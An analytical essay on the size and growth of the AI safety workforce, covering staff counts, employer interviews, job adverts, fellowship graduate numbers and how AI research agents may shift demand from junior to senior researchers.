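Counting staff shows how many people are employed, which grant totals can't. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time staff count as one) worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 on non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

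The technical figure is closer to the number of people doing safety research, though it includes staff of training programmes such as MATS. The author listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and guessed the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The largest were the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with 31.

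The post estimates that technical staff grew 21% a year, but that rate is shaky because the author gave each organisation its 2025 size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. All the growth in the curve therefore comes from new organisations. Comparing the author's estimates for 2022 and 2025 gives 26% a year, which is probably too high because the later list is more complete. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 people, compared with 300 in the 2022 estimate. Starting from 386 gives 16% a year, which is probably too low because many of those organisations were smaller in 2022.

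Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it missed many people, especially at the laboratories. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. The author agreed that the laboratory figures could be too low, since they cover only teams that work on safety full time. Another reader noticed that the new list had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the current total was probably also 50% to 100% higher than estimated, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. On the EA Forum, where the post also appeared, a reader named organisations that the author had not heard of.

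The count predates the 2026 experiments with research agents, so it doesn't measure their effect, but it is useful as a baseline. At 21% growth a year, the 2025 figure of 600 people would rise to about 730 in 2026 and 880 in 2027 even if research didn't get cheaper. A count of 900 in 2027 would therefore roughly match the old trend. The uncertainty in the 2025 figure is also larger than several years of growth.

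### What employers told MATS Research

Unlike a count, interviews can show why employers hire as they do. John Teichman of MATS Research carried out 23 interviews in late 2025, mostly with team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. The interviewees came from laboratories, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

Safety organisations' main complaint was a lack of senior people. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, and an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms the few it has. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision and can contribute straight away. Because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, they trust a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust credentials, interviews or even publications.

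MATS Research sorts researchers into types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, and Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers help other people's research along, for example by managing projects that span several organisations. In late 2025, employers of technical staff still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

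Headcounts could differ greatly depending on which of those expectations is right. According to Teichman, most safety organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. If that remains true, more Connectors will mean more organisations and more jobs for Iterators, but if agents do the iterating, a Connector may need only a couple of colleagues.

Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. MATS also runs a fellowship for new researchers and chose whom to interview, so its view of the field shaped the sample. When a reader asked how well the 2024 version of the study had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked, though he thought its categories were still sound. It is too early to tell whether the forecasts for junior work are right. If Africa's forecast for well-specified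 execution is right, a timeline of two to five years is too slow.

A year later, Rodriguez (2026) described the same shortage in *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She said that many safety organisations "can't grow as fast as they need to" because they can't find the right people, even though money is available for good projects. She was urging listeners to change careers and named no organisation that was short of staff. She also disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of the charity's biggest funders.

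### Job adverts

Job adverts are a partial check on what employers say. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected every open post from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of the 69 posts, 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6% (about four) were open to early-career applicants. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four years.

These data are consistent with the interviews, but they cover only one day and eight organisations. Without a similar snapshot from 2023, they can't show whether AI tools reduced the number of junior posts or whether there were never many. Some senior posts, such as chief of staff, also involve no research. The senior share could be higher than 46%, since employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

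Weronika (2026) covered a longer period, with 3,654 safety and security posts that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The data have no labels for seniority. They do show what kinds of work employers advertise:

| Skill required | All posts | Posts at AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 43% | 37% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% |

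A post can need more than one skill. Nearly half of the adverts from AI companies asked for information security, which mostly means protecting a company's systems and models from intruders. A company could hire hundreds of security staff without employing any more safety researchers, so counts of "AI safety jobs" can rise for reasons that have little to do with cheaper research. Only 4% of all posts asked for both research and management, the combination a supervisor needs. This figure doesn't show how scarce supervisors are, because Weronika expects the board to miss many senior posts.

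### Thousands of newcomers

People usually enter the field through a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which they do research under a mentor. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish one in 2026. Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship, says it typically accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. Laboratories have started running their own fellowships, including an OpenAI pilot for outside researchers that began in September 2026.

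If the field had 600 technical staff and grew by 21%, it would add about 126 jobs in a year, or one for every 16 to 20 graduates. Doubling the estimated size of the field would still leave eight to ten graduates for each new job. Competition is less severe than that, because some posts open up when people leave and some fellows are students or already have jobs. But the field is not short of new researchers.

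About 80% of MATS fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, a much higher share than this arithmetic suggests. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analysed more than 600 people who had listed a fellowship on LinkedIn and found that most of those now in the field work for nonprofits, though its author, Chris, calls the results directional. It also found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, which can look like a career in safety but isn't a job.

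An 80% rate would be hard to sustain, because it would put 1,600 to 2,000 of the 2026 graduates into safety work, about three times the technical staff counted in 2025. Unless the field has grown far faster than anyone has counted, many graduates will have to do something else. The share of 2026 graduates with a safety job in late 2027 would be a good measure of whether cheaper research is creating jobs for new people.

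Fellowships also take up the time of people who can mentor, who are scarce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per round. If every fellowship had the same ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 graduates a year would need about 1,700 to 2,100 mentors, counting a mentor once for each round. The field has perhaps 600 to 1,200 technical staff, many of them too junior to mentor. Other programmes probably give each mentor more fellows or use mentors from outside the field.

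### Shortage or caution

Experienced people who try to join the field give a different account from employers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to move into the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, in fields such as technology, law, policy and operations.

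One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five of the people interviewed about hiring said they screened candidates' values partly by their familiarity with the AI safety community, which newcomers from government or industry are unlikely to have.

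The sample leans towards frustrated applicants, since most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject. Many of them wanted jobs in operations or policy. Employers also have some reason to be cautious. One found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

A shortage of supervisors and distrust of unfamiliar candidates can both limit hiring, because an organisation with few supervisors has good reason to be picky. If supervision is the limit, tools that save senior people time should lead to more hiring. If employers mainly distrust people they don't know, longer trials or shared assessments of candidates would do more for headcount than those tools, which will do little. Some employers told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent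 researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could try out more people.

### Recruiting senior people from other fields

A field can also recruit supervisors from other fields. In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize for young mathematicians, in July, became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported that the institute would develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI's risks. The institute's targets were 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten (2026).

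A staff of 100 would be twice the size of the largest technical team in the 2025 count and equal to a sixth of the 600 people counted. Most of the recruits would be new to safety, so they would add more to the field than the same number of people hired from other safety groups, which is where Resolution will find some of its staff. These are targets, though, and strong mathematicians still have to learn which safety questions matter before they can supervise other people's work on them.

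Cheaper safety research doesn't seem to have prompted the institute's creation. AI's success at mathematics probably helps the institute recruit, since mathematicians who doubt their future in their own subject have a reason to move. Astral Codex Ten recommends the work to them as "un-automatable". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in May that one of its models had made a crucial geometry finding on a problem Tsimerman had tried to solve.

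Laboratories and training programmes have started to recruit experienced people too. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two additions from the autumn: a paid residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. These address the shortage more directly than another programme for graduates would.

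### More people, fewer juniors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a field has 120 senior researchers who each supervise four juniors, for a total of 600 people. If a funder doubles its budget and AI halves the cost of each study, the field still employs at most 600, because no senior is free to supervise another junior. The extra money goes on pay and compute or stays unspent. Headcount can grow only if the field gains seniors or each senior supervises more juniors.

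| Situation | Seniors | Juniors per senior | Juniors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 120 | 4 | 480 | 600 |
| 40 seniors arrive from other fields | 160 | 4 | 640 | 800 |
| AI saves supervisors' time, so they take on more juniors | 120 | 6 | 720 | 840 |
| AI does half of the juniors' work | 120 | 2 | 240 | 360 |
| AI does half of the juniors' work and 100 seniors arrive | 220 | 2 | 440 | 660 |

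In the last row, the field grows by 10% while the number of junior posts falls by 8%. Counting only the total would make AI look good for jobs in safety research, even though new graduates would have fewer posts available to them.

The fall in junior posts would eventually reduce the number of seniors too. If one junior in twelve becomes senior each year, cutting the number of juniors from 480 to 240 would cut new seniors from 40 a year to 20. Employers have limited reason to worry about this, because a junior they train can leave for a competitor. Philanthropic funders can take a longer view, and fellowships already move part of the cost of training away from employers, but a few months under a mentor is a poor replacement for several years in a team.

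### Supervising more people or replacing them

The most important unknown in the table is whether AI tools increase or reduce the number of people a senior researcher supervises. None of these surveys measured that number for senior safety researchers, before or after AI agents came into use, so the evidence is indirect.

Attendance at office hours fell at OpenAI. This is the best sign that teams could get larger, since every question an agent answers saves a more experienced colleague's time. OpenAI didn't report that its senior people took on more juniors as a result.

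More of the evidence suggests that agents replace juniors. Some laboratory teams told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features alone. Interviewees said senior engineers used these tools far better than juniors. Seniors noticed and corrected the AI's bad designs, while juniors often accepted tangled code that someone later had to rewrite. A junior with an agent may therefore need more supervision than one without. The software company He and colleagues studied fits this pattern, since managers there gained most from the tools and the typical reviewer commented on no more of other people's work than before.

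OpenAI and Kirgis and colleagues both found that agents need supervision too. An employer with too few senior people has to compare what an hour of a senior person's time yields when spent on a junior with what it yields when spent on an agent. Say a senior has 20 hours a week for supervision and a new junior takes up five of them. After two years the junior might need only one, which would let the senior lead a much bigger team. But an employer who expects agents to improve that much within a year has little reason to wait two years for a junior to do so.

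The best reason to hire juniors is that some of them learn to choose good research questions, which agents have so far done badly. MATS Research found that this skill, known as research taste, is the hardest to cultivate. Teichman said that laboratories still want Iterators but increasingly want ones with extreme research taste. A few unusually able beginners can therefore still enter the field, but there are far fewer places than fellows seeking one.
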